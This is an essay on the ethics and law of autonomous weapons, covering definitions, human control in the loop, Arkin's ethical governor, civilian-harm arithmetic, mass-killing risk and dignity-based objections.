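# Autonomous weapons and the duty to prevent harm: may machines decide to kill without human control?

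## What an autonomous weapon is and what preventing harm requires

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Landmines fit that description, so armies have used simple autonomous weapons for well over a century. Cheap sensors and machine learning (software that learns from examples to recognise things) now let engineers build weapons that search a wide area for a kind of target. Governments, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone may use these weapons. Both sides appeal to the duty to protect people from wrongful harm. Some hold that machines could fulfil that duty better than frightened or vengeful soldiers do. Others expect indiscriminate killing, or think that killing by machine wrongs its victims however accurate the machine is.

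Suppose an officer launches a drone with the instruction to attack any armoured vehicle within a square ten kilometres on a side, for the next hour. The officer has decided that an attack is worth making and has chosen the type of target, the area, the time limit and the size of the warhead. After launch, the software compares what the camera picks up with a stored description of an armoured vehicle, selects one of the vehicles that match, and sets the moment of the strike. Nobody has decided that this particular vehicle, with these people in and around it, should be destroyed now. The officer will not know whether it is an armoured ambulance, whether its crew have climbed out with their hands up, or whether a bus has stopped beside it.

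This ignorance is the central concern of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. ICRC (2026) warned that the user of such a weapon "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck", and knows only roughly when and where the strike will happen. The organisation nonetheless objects to talk of machines making decisions, arguing that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. That is true of the officer and the drone. The common phrase "a machine decides to kill" is shorthand for the narrower claim that a person decides there will be an attack and software determines whom or what it hits.

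### Which weapons count

The most widely copied definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a policy directive that dates from 2012. On this definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. The department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a general class of targets, or a model of tank, does not. The officer's drone is therefore autonomous, but it would be semi-autonomous if it were sent against five tanks that a scout had just reported.

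The boundary is less clear than it seems. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether they are still attacking the group a human chose.

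The definition in ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) is close to the American one but describes how the weapon works. After a person activates the weapon, it uses force when information from its sensors fits a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon doesn't have to use artificial intelligence. The definition covers mines that explode under a certain weight, rapid-firing guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, and some loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it and explode), at least in the modes where they choose targets themselves.

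The American definition also covers the ship defence guns, since it explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override but that can fire without the operator acting. It covers loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to search for and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. Mines fit its wording too, but the department excludes them from the directive. Neither definition covers a homing missile fired at an aircraft the pilot has selected, however sophisticated the missile's guidance.

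Some writers and governments prefer a much narrower definition. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) compare the broad definitions with "demanding" ones, such as the British defence ministry's former requirement that an autonomous system be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any system meets that standard, so the ministry could easily state that it had no such weapons. Other demanding definitions refer to machines that can alter their own rules while in use. Lundgren and Wood reply that nobody could adequately test such a machine before fielding it, so existing law would already forbid it, and the definition would settle the moral argument before it began. They also find the broad definition too broad for most purposes because it groups landmines with missile interceptors.

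Both complaints seem right. The broad definition is the fairer place to start, but it makes a single verdict on "autonomous weapons" unlikely, because a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and a drone that hunts for people in a town pose very different risks. Diplomats have moved towards the broad version. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reported that there was still no agreed international definition. By November Lundgren and Wood could cite one from the United Nations expert group. It largely follows the American wording but covers only lethal systems, meaning those whose attacks can result in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad as well, because a weapon built only to destroy objects can still kill people if debris falls on an inhabited area.

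### In, on and out of the loop

In discussions of control, a person is in, on or out of the "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a person in the loop, the officer's drone would send back a picture of each vehicle and wait for approval. With a person on the loop, it would attack unless someone watching the screen stopped it. With everyone out of the loop, perhaps because the enemy had jammed the radio link, no one could approve or stop an attack.

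People match these terms to the official categories differently. The Congressional Research Service equates the American definition of an autonomous weapon with "human out of the loop", yet the definition also covers supervised weapons, where a person is on the loop. Speed is part of the reason for treating the two alike. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia-style entry on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a set area. A commander can switch it off, but the entry still classes it as out of the loop, along with the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, because a person monitors and reacts much more slowly than the machine. Being able to intervene is of little use if the attack ends before anyone can do so.

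An observer also cannot always tell the operator's role from the hardware. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. According to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target, which puts that person in the loop. The drone could apparently attack without this approval, but policy and design choices require it. Many who want to limit these weapons therefore ask for "meaningful human control", which means that people have enough understanding, judgement and power to intervene that the attack remains a person's decision.

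That demand also explains why decision-support systems belong in the discussion. These programs propose or rank targets but leave the order to a person, and the ICRC excludes them from its definition of an autonomous weapon. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argue in *Defining Autonomy* that the definition should change. In their view, the software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs the strike matters more than the drone, and should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can do those things without an operator.

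Their proposal would still leave out a program whose every suggestion a human approves, but there is a different reason to include that case. Christian Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, evidence to a British parliamentary committee, pointed out that giving a machine more functions can reduce human control to an unacceptable level well before the machine performs all of them. Suppose software lists forty vehicles, and an officer has ten seconds to judge each one, seeing only the picture and score that the software supplies. The officer is in the loop, but may still be subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own evidence should have prevailed. If that bias is strong enough, the officer's approvals will have little effect on what the software has already decided. Experiments are needed to test whether it is that strong.

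### Why preventing harm can permit killing

John Stuart Mill gave the idea of preventing harm its best-known form in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that society may rightfully use power over its members against their will only to prevent harm to others. Mill was writing about law and social pressure within a country, and his principle does not by itself settle whom a soldier may shoot. But he also held that people can do harm by failing to act, and that a state may compel its citizens to take a fair share in the common defence. The principle of preventing harm, as writers on war use it, develops both ideas into a duty to protect people from wrongful harm. This duty can justify force, but only force that protects someone.

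The ethics of defence also covers whom a defender may use force against. If a gunman is about to murder a child and only a bullet will stop him, most people think that a rescuer may shoot. The number of deaths cannot explain this judgement, because one person dies either way and the judgement stays the same if there are three gunmen and one child. The usual explanation is that the gunmen are liable to attack, meaning that by their own conduct they have lost the moral protection people ordinarily have against being killed, so the rescuer does not wrong them. The force must still be necessary to stop the threat and proportionate to it, and shooting a gunman who has thrown down his weapon is no longer necessary. A passer-by has done nothing to lose her protection, and the rescuer may not kill her as a means of saving the child.

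Philosophers disagree about how this applies to war. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), defended the traditional view that soldiers on both sides may attack one another because all of them have made themselves dangerous. Jeff McMahan replied in *Killing in War* (2009) that people become liable to attack by being morally responsible for a wrongful threat. In his view, a soldier who defends a country against unjust invasion is not liable, because the threat that soldier poses is not wrongful. The law follows the traditional view and bases liability on combatant status, partly because no one on a battlefield can assess each opponent's responsibility.

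The dispute matters for machines because a sensor registers shapes, heat and movement. Under the traditional view, those can be good evidence of liability, at least when the shape is a tank's. McMahan's view makes them poor evidence, whether a human soldier or a drone relies on them. Even status can be hard to judge from appearances. Enemark observes that detecting something with the size and shape of a rifle does not establish who is carrying it or why. Still, writers on both sides agree on most of the people an attacker must spare, including civilians who take no part in the fighting, the wounded, and soldiers who have surrendered.

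War also kills people who are not liable and whom nobody aimed at. Most moral views other than pacifism sometimes allow this as a side effect of preventing something much worse. These people have lost none of their rights, so killing them needs a stronger justification than killing an attacker does, and anyone whose attack endangers them owes them a real effort to avoid their deaths.

### What the law of war requires

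The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, turns much of this into rules. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it accepts the core of the rules below as binding custom.

Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects, never civilians. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. When in doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must assume that they are. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. This test depends on what the commander could reasonably foresee, so whether an attack kills civilians does not by itself determine whether it was lawful.

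Article 57 also requires precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

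Under Article 51, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military target, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The article also counts disproportionate attacks as indiscriminate, even when they hit their intended target. One mistaken strike, like one stray rifle bullet, does not show that the weapon itself is indiscriminate.

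These duties fall on people. The ICRC insists that commanders and combatants must judge whether an attack is lawful and remain answerable for that judgement, even where machines carry out technical tasks. The question is therefore whether the officer, at the moment of launch, can know enough about the next hour across a hundred square kilometres, rather than whether the drone "obeys the law". In empty desert, perhaps the officer can. On a road full of refugees, with the radio link gone, nobody can carry out the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be wrong. Limits on time and area do not remove the problem. The Harpy has both, but Enemark notes that it apparently cannot break off if people unexpectedly come close to the radar it is attacking.

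Armed forces have so far managed the difficulty mostly by restricting how they use autonomous weapons. The ICRC reports that, apart from mines, they generally aim these weapons at objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. They mostly use them where civilians are absent or kept out, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC sees these restrictions weakening as armed forces become interested in more kinds of target and in offensive uses.

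### Three questions for the evidence

Would autonomous weapons cause less wrongful harm than soldiers do with current weapons? Answering this requires comparing machine errors with human errors in similar conditions. The comparison also extends beyond single incidents. Enemark describes the worry that machines could reduce unjust deaths in each incident but increase the total, if fighting at machine speed made wars start or escalate more easily.

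As a legal minimum, commanders must be able to direct autonomous weapons at military targets rather than civilians. If nobody can direct a weapon at a specific military target in a crowded town, using it there is unlawful, even if troops would have killed more civilians by breaking the rules. Tests of recognition software, accident inquiries and reports from wars can help show whether commanders have enough control, though findings about a ship's gun may be of little use in judging a drone over a city.

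Some people hold that a human decision is owed to the person who dies, whatever the result. In their view, only a moral agent, a being who can understand reasons and answer for acting on them, may decide that someone should be killed. Measurements of accuracy cannot confirm or refute this view. Evidence is indirectly relevant because it can show whether a person who approves a machine's target in a few seconds has made the kind of decision required.

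## The argument that machines could kill fewer innocent people

The best-known moral case for autonomous weapons starts from how badly people behave in war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would die as a result. Arkin is a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the US Army helped fund his research. He expects machines to behave better than the soldiers they replace, but not perfectly. Some writers still expect machines to reduce casualties by removing human bias and slow reactions, as Vincent Bain reports in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks* (2026), a paper for a US Army ethics symposium.

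### Why a machine might hold fire

Arkin begins with the premise that soldiers often wrong civilians because of their mental state. He relies on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, based on a survey of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily, and about 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, 60% of the marines and 45% of the soldiers did not say that they would. Those who were very angry were about twice as likely to have mistreated noncombatants, and violations were also more common among those who had lost a team member. Arkin adds other causes from the military literature, including the wish for revenge after heavy losses and the strain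 on understaffed units.

These figures support a link between anger and misconduct, but they do not show how many civilians the troops killed unlawfully. They also do not show what share of civilian deaths comes from anger and fear, rather than from bad information or lawful attacks that commanders expected to kill bystanders. Taking emotion out of the decision could prevent at most that share of deaths.

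Some forces also kill civilians as a matter of policy. Arkin cites the scholar Hugo Slim's list of motives, which includes ethnic cleansing, collective punishment, looting and the belief that killing civilians will help to win the war. He answers that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That is true, but a commander who wants to punish a village can send machines that will carry out the order.

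The next premise is that a machine feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and does not get tired. *Warfare* quotes an official at the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command as saying in 2005, "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." Critics answer that a machine has no compassion either. Human Rights Watch warned in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that taking people out of the decision would weaken non-legal protections for civilians, such as a soldier's reluctance to kill. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges such objections, which fault the weapons for not being human. It is hard to measure whether soldiers' cruelty kills more people than their mercy saves, because a decision not to shoot usually leaves no record.

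Arkin's most persuasive premise is that a machine need not protect itself. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint and the driver ignores a signal to stop. The driver may be a suicide bomber or rushing a relative to hospital. A soldier who waits to find out may die, so many soldiers will shoot. A robot could wait until the car stopped or exploded, and its army would lose only equipment. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy. It works only while no one else is in danger. If the robot is guarding a platoon or a queue of civilians, waiting puts them at risk.

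Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors and to combine information faster than people can. They could record what the soldiers beside them do, which might discourage crimes. He argues that if a robot ever obeyed the law better than soldiers do, there might be "a moral imperative for its use". He compares this with Human Rights Watch's own view that armies fighting in cities ought to use precision-guided bombs.

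### The ethical governor

Whether the robot at the checkpoint would in fact wait depends on how people program it. Arkin's proposal is an "ethical governor", a piece of software between the program that issues attack commands and the weapon itself. The name comes from the device that kept steam engines running at a safe speed. Arkin's group built a prototype and ran it on a simulated drone. It works as follows:

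1. The drone's control program issues a command to attack. In the tests it did this for every enemy target the drone had identified. Each target comes with a label, such as "combatant", and a certainty score, which has to exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. The governor compares the scene with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. Others come from the orders for the mission, such as the limits of the area where the drone may fire. One match is enough to stop the attack.
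3. If no prohibition applies, the governor looks for an obligation to attack, for instance an order to destroy enemy convoys. Without one, the drone does not fire.
4. The governor estimates the collateral damage. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for the release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to people and buildings nearby. It compares this harm with the target's military importance, on a scale from one to five. At level one it permits no collateral damage, and at level five it permits even a high amount. If the harm is too great, it tries a less powerful weapon.
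5. If an option passes, the attack goes ahead in that form. Otherwise the governor vetoes it and reports the reason to the operator and the planning software.

In one simulated mission, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because they were in a cemetery, which counted as protected cultural property. In another, a convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor selected a release point that spared both buildings, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi. These results show that the software applied its rules correctly, but they are no evidence that a real drone could recognise a funeral.

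The governor accepts several inputs without verifying them, including the labels and certainty scores, the positions of hospitals and civilians, and the predicted effects of each bomb. Arkin's group described accurate target recognition as a major assumption of the research. If the recognition software labels a wedding party as fighters with 99% certainty, an attack on the party can pass every check.

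Somebody must also choose the number for military importance, and choosing it involves much of the moral judgement. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 reply to Arkin, distinguishes two proportionality problems. The easy one is choosing and aiming a weapon to minimise collateral damage, and the hard one is deciding whether the military gain is worth any civilian deaths at all. The governor addresses the easy problem but takes the answer to the hard one from a table, which Arkin's group filled with hypothetical values for the demonstration.

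The reply also objects to the vocabulary. Another part of Arkin's design has a variable called "guilt", which rises each time a person reports a violation and disables the weapon once it passes a limit. "Weapons disabler" would describe this just as well, and would not suggest to a legislator that the machine has a conscience.

Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), doubts that rules of this kind can capture the judgements soldiers have to make. In many places, men who take no part in the fighting carry rifles as a matter of honour. A badly wounded soldier lying alone may look exactly like a soldier lying in ambush. People often tell the difference from context and from their expectations of how others behave. Sparrow finds it hard to imagine a computer doing so without human-level general intelligence.

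Arkin answers that a machine does not need a person's full moral faculties to do better than soldiers in narrow, well-understood situations. The philosopher Erich Riesen develops this reply in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022). Riesen holds that people make the moral judgements beforehand, about what counts as surrender or how much collateral damage is acceptable, and that only tests can show whether the machine applies them reliably. This seems a good answer for places where people can foresee what the weapon will meet, such as the deep sea. It is much weaker for a town, where the right decision may depend on facts that nobody thought to write down.

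### An ideal machine and a bad soldier

Arkin's comparison can look unfair because it pairs a machine that does not yet exist with soldiers at their worst. Enemark notes that defenders of these weapons measure them against human frailty and ignore how humans could improve. If soldiers behaved worse, the standard for machines would fall too. *Wishful Mnemonics* recommends finding out when soldiers' judgement fails and spending the money on training and closer supervision instead.

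Defenders of the argument reply that civilians will face real soldiers rather than ideal ones, and that better laws and training have not ended atrocities. Arkin is also more cautious than many who cite him. He expects success "not soon and not easily", and in wars between states rather than against insurgents. He supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards, so he is not defending the use of machines with a worse record than human soldiers.

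A more serious problem is that the comparison leaves out remotely piloted drones. Their operators may be thousands of kilometres away and have no need to shoot in self-defence, so an autonomous drone has no advantage on this point. Arkin can reply that operators still make mistakes, and that killing from a great distance may dull their sense of what they are doing. But engineers could also fit a remotely piloted drone with a governor, software that could veto an attack the operator proposed. This would restrain an angry operator while keeping a person involved who might notice that the supposed fighters are carrying a coffin.

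Removing the human operator would then help civilians only where the weapon cannot communicate with an operator, or where the operator would respond too late. Sparrow lists such cases among the military reasons for autonomy: an enemy can jam or destroy communications, submarines must stay silent, and air combat can depend on decisions made within seconds. These are reasons for an army to want the weapon, but they do not show that fewer civilians would die.

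### Sparing soldiers and the duty to use machines

Soldiers' lives count too. In 2010, the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended remotely piloted drones with a principle of unnecessary risk: people who send soldiers to do something good must not expose them to lethal danger that the task does not require. A military that is acting justly would therefore be obliged to replace a crewed aircraft with a drone if it could do so without a significant loss of capability.

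Strawser does not extend this reasoning to autonomous weapons, though it seems to apply to them. He thinks stronger reasons can override the principle, and that the objections to autonomous weapons are strong enough to do so. "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible," he told UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*.

Riesen replies that Strawser counts too few kinds of risk. Soldiers and drone crews also suffer trauma and carry guilt for wrongful killings, so Riesen would extend the principle to psychological and moral risk. On this view, an army fighting justly would have a strong reason to use an autonomous weapon even if it only matched the average record of human-controlled drones in following the laws of war, because fewer people would have to kill. Riesen concludes that states should continue developing the weapons, but does not say that using them would be right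 all things considered.

The extension is harder to defend than Strawser's original principle. A soldier clearly benefits from avoiding a bullet, but a society may not benefit when nobody feels much guilt about a dead civilian, since the prospect of guilt can make people careful. Riesen answers that spreading responsibility will not make a machine careless, but it could still make the designers and commanders who share that responsibility less careful.

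Riesen also argues that armies should use non-lethal means when they can do so without needless danger to their troops. Armies can send a machine into that danger instead, so it might disarm an enemy whom soldiers would have to shoot. The engineer John Canning has proposed machines that target weapons instead of the people holding them. If such machines worked, armed civilians whom frightened soldiers mistake for fighters would be disarmed instead of killed. Riesen acknowledges that a remotely controlled machine would offer this benefit too.

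According to Modern Diplomacy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany has suggested that deployment could become a duty to civilians, and the philosopher Daniel Statman has drawn an analogy with driverless cars. Driving also seemed to need judgement that nobody could program, yet machines are becoming safer at it than people. One weakness of the analogy is that an enemy will study how a weapon recognises its targets and try to mislead it, while other drivers do not usually try to make a driverless car crash.

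Which civilians benefit also matters. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without assuming that fewer deaths overall always justify a policy. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 will probably die. One policy halves everyone's risk, which lowers the expected toll to 20. Another cuts the risk for 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raises it for the remaining million to 1 in 100,000. This lowers the expected toll to 11, but many people find it objectionable that a million people face five times their original risk for the benefit of the rest.

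An army that protected its own soldiers by increasing the danger to foreign villagers would be doing something similar. Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. Autonomous weapons must expose the other side's civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technically feasible. They compare the weapons to a dam above a flood-prone valley. The dam might burst, but if it drowns fewer villagers than the floods did, the villagers have reason to accept it. They think some weapons could meet the conditions, such as those that attack only armoured vehicles crossing a border.

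### Harm per strike and total harm

Even if these arguments are right that machines would kill fewer civilians per attack, machines could still kill more civilians over a whole war. Suppose that strikes directed by people kill 12 civilians per 100 strikes, and strikes by machines kill 6. Machine strikes are also cheaper and put no pilots at risk, so the army carries out three times as many. It now launches 300 strikes and kills 18 civilians, when it would have launched 100 and killed 12.

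To find the break-even point, let *h* be the number of civilians killed per human-directed strike, *m* the number killed per machine strike, and *k* the factor by which strikes become more frequent. For every strike that people would have carried out, machines kill *k* × *m* civilians instead of *h*, so they reduce the total only if *k* is smaller than *h*/*m*. Here *h*/*m* is 0.12/0.06, or 2. If strikes double, 200 machine strikes kill 12 civilians, as many as 100 human-directed strikes. If strikes triple, machines would have to kill fewer than 4 civilians per 100 strikes to do better than people.

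More frequent wars would also increase the number of strikes. If machines made strikes 1.5 times as frequent within each war and wars 1.4 times as frequent, there would be 2.1 times as many strikes overall, and halving the death rate would no longer make up for the increase.

This calculation leaves out any good that the extra strikes do. With the 200 additional strikes, the toll is 18, which is 6 more than the original 12. If those strikes prevent more than 6 wrongful deaths (more than 3 per 100 extra strikes), perhaps by stopping an army that is massacring civilians, using the machines leads to fewer wrongful deaths overall. On views like Simpson and Müller's, that would still not settle the matter if the people rescued and the people put at greater risk were different groups.

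Critics worry that states would use force more often if machines replaced soldiers, because dead and traumatised soldiers are among the main things that deter democracies from fighting. Riesen replies that the same objection applies to remotely piloted drones and to every earlier invention that made war safer for one side, so critics would need evidence that autonomous weapons are different. He is right that the objection is not specific to these weapons, but an effect common to many weapons can still be harmful. The break-even formula depends on the size of any increase in the use of force, whether or not earlier weapons also caused one. Defenders who claim that fewer civilians will die in total therefore need to estimate that increase.

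Another reply is that states sometimes use force too rarely. Nathan Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, considers states that would be justified in helping a victim of unjust aggression but find direct military help too risky. If autonomous weapons made such help possible, they could reduce injustice even while increasing fighting. This depends heavily on who has the weapons, since they would also make it easier for an aggressor to act.

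### One fault in thousands of weapons

An average error rate also doesn't show whether mistakes will be spread out or happen together. If 1,000 human crews each have a 1% chance of mistaking a certain kind of civilian truck for a missile launcher, and their errors are independent, about 10 crews will make the mistake. Suppose instead that 1,000 weapons run identical software, with a 1% chance of a fault that makes all of them attack such trucks. The expected number of mistaken attacks is still 10, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000.

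A short trial could therefore be very misleading. The weapons might complete hundreds of attacks without error because none of them had encountered that truck. Simpson and Müller make a related point about mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug is acceptably safe, so regulators have to look at results across everyone who takes it. Simpson and Müller propose that public authorities license each type of autonomous weapon in the same way. But if the weapons share a fault, even a large number of attacks is reassuring only if the conditions varied enough to expose it.

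Defenders can point out that identical software also makes repair easier. Once engineers understand a fault, one update can correct every weapon, whereas an army has to train each new recruit. Human errors are not independent either, because crews share orders, training and false intelligence. The advantage in repair still depends on somebody noticing the fault before many weapons have acted on it, and an enemy who discovers it first has a strong reason to exploit it. Arkin wants armies to introduce autonomous weapons gradually and under restrictions, which would limit the damage. *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, a policy paper by Müller, rejects a ban but calls for special standards of reliability. Both precautions would be hard for an army to keep up while it was losing a war.

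### Mass killing by a few people

The argument so far assumes that the weapons' users want to spare civilians. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has warned about users who want to harm them. In 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, released the short film *Slaughterbots*. In the film, which is set in the near future, unknown attackers use swarms of tiny drones that identify and kill politicians and student activists.

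Russell's moral argument is that weapons that find their own victims would let a few people kill as many as they have weapons for. Killing thousands of people with rifles takes many willing killers, and some may refuse, desert or talk. A few people with autonomous weapons could also choose their victims by political opinion or ethnic group. Accuracy would not prevent this, because a weapon that identified members of an ethnic group perfectly would be well suited to genocide. The ethical governor would not help either, since murderers would remove it or write their own list of prohibitions.

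Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, replied that armies already had ways to defeat small drones and were developing more, and that a treaty would not stop terrorists from improvising such weapons. Russell and three co-authors answered in January 2018 that the weapons could still plausibly become a means of mass destruction, and that the history of arms control did not support Scharre's pessimism about bans. A treaty cannot remove the knowledge needed to build a crude weapon, but terrorists would find it harder to obtain large numbers of reliable ones if no army was buying them.

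Even an unlikely massacre can outweigh a steady benefit. Suppose, with invented figures again, that lawful use of autonomous weapons saves 600 civilians a year, but their spread creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, and the weapons would save lives on balance only if the yearly chance of such an attack were below 0.6%. Nobody can estimate that probability with much confidence. Arkin's argument also gives no reason to think it is low, because his evidence concerns soldiers who lose control of themselves, whereas a massacre of this kind would be deliberate.

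## The argument that a machine should not decide to kill, however accurate it is

Heyns (2017) argues in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* that armies should not let a machine choose which people to kill, even if Arkin proves right and the machine kills fewer people wrongfully than soldiers do. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, raised the issue at the United Nations Human Rights Council in 2013 as its expert on unlawful killings. He separated the question "can they do it?" from "should they do it?" and answered no to the second, whatever the answer to the first.

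Critics of autonomous weapons give three arguments that a machine should not decide to kill, however accurate it is, and often treat them as one. They argue that killing by machine denies the victim's dignity, that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, and that it cannot show mercy. An example helps to separate these arguments. An army is about to attack two enemy fighters in a town. Leila lives next door to one of them, and Omar lives next door to the other. The army sends a careless soldier to Leila's street, with a 10% chance that he will wrongfully kill her. It sends an autonomous weapon to Omar's street, with a 2% chance that it will wrongfully kill him. If the army could use the same kind of attacker in both streets, should it choose the soldier or the weapon?

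### Dignity

The argument from dignity can be set out like this:

1. Even a person whom the enemy may lawfully kill has a right to dignity, which includes treatment as a separate and irreplaceable individual.
2. Respecting that right requires a human being, who understands what a death is, to consider whether force is necessary in this case.
3. A fully autonomous weapon attacks whoever fits its target profile, and no human being considers the case.
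4. The weapon therefore violates the dignity of the people it kills, even if it never makes a mistake.

Heyns compares the weapon to a mandatory death penalty. A legislature that makes execution compulsory for everyone who meets certain criteria has decided who will die before it knows anything about them. Human rights lawyers widely regard such laws as a violation of the right to life, and Heyns thinks that someone who programs a target profile does much the same thing. The philosopher Peter Asaro gives the second premise a legal basis. As Heyns reports, Asaro argues that the law of war implicitly allows people to use lethal force only after deliberating. On this view, people have no legal power to kill without deliberating, so they can't delegate that power to a machine.

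The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) also distinguishes the cause of a killing from the reason for it. If an autonomous weapon kills a soldier, investigators can say the cause was that he matched its target profile. But they may be unable to say what justified attacking him in those circumstances, because nobody made that judgement.

However, armies have long killed people without considering them individually. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) describes an artillery operator who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions. The shell might kill anyone there, or no one. If it kills a particular soldier, the only explanation may be that he was a combatant in the wrong place. Leveringhaus sees no moral difference between this case and one in which a programmer sends a weapon against enemy combatants and the weapon selects one of them. During the Kosovo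 war, NATO pilots bombed coordinates from 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. If autonomous weapons are wrong under the second premise, much of ordinary warfare seems to be wrong too.

Some defenders of the argument may accept that conclusion. Others can reply that the mortar crew has at least decided that this position should come under fire now, while the user of an autonomous weapon cannot know exactly what it will hit or when. This difference is real but one of degree. A landmine's user knows even less, and the ICRC itself describes mines as a primitive form of delegating the decision to kill. Heyns requires deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to the attack, not before every shot. He would probably accept a weapon that entered a building and killed one commander whom a person had identified, provided it struck soon after launch. He objects to weapons without meaningful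 human control, a smaller class than weapons that select their own targets.

Leila's case shows an ambiguity in the second premise. If dignity requires that somebody actually consider the victim, the careless soldier violates hers too, because he takes no care to consider her. Perhaps it is enough that the attacker is capable of considering her. Renic and Schwarz (2023) take roughly this view in *Crimes of Dispassion*, arguing that people constantly fall short of the standards for using force, but machines lack the capacity to meet them. It is hard to see what Leila gains from a capacity that the soldier does not use, while she faces five times Omar's risk of death. If she knew the odds, she would probably ask for the machine. The ICRC cites a 2015 survey in which 60% of respondents would rather be attacked by a remotely controlled weapon than an autonomous one, but the question did not say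 that the remotely controlled weapon was more likely to kill them.

Heyns accepts that following his view could lead to more deaths. He replies that human rights protect a dignified life, not just survival, and that societies do not always take the safest option. For example, torture remains wrong even if it would save people from a bomb. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner to be shot down, partly because this would violate the dignity of those on board.

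In both of Heyns's examples, though, the state would sacrifice one person to protect others. Omar's case is different, because the machine makes him safer and he would also be the one to suffer any indignity. The examples fit the fighter next door better, since he would suffer the indignity for Omar's benefit. The dignity argument therefore looks stronger as a complaint by fighters than on behalf of civilians.

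Skerker, Purves and Jenkins make a complaint of that kind in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only in relation to other human combatants, who can understand the value of a life, so an army that sends a machine breaks an unwritten contract. This would explain why a shell differs from an autonomous weapon, since a human combatant fires the shell at his targets. The argument doesn't directly apply to Leila or Omar, who never gave up the right. It also depends on an agreement that no soldier has signed, and a soldier given the choice might care more about his chances of survival than about whether a human attacks him.

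Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of enemies, but concedes that the strongest form of this argument requires the robot itself to be the killer. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, the disrespect is largely a matter of convention. Conventions can still matter. The law of war protects the bodies of the dead, who feel nothing, and customs help to determine what counts as an insult to them. But customs change, and people may come to see an attack by a machine as no more insulting than shelling.

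If convention decides the matter, public repugnance is evidence of what the convention is. It is much weaker evidence that a practice is wrong in itself. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" in 2019. Leveringhaus replies that the "yuck" factor is notoriously unreliable, because people can feel disgust at harmless things and none at serious wrongs.

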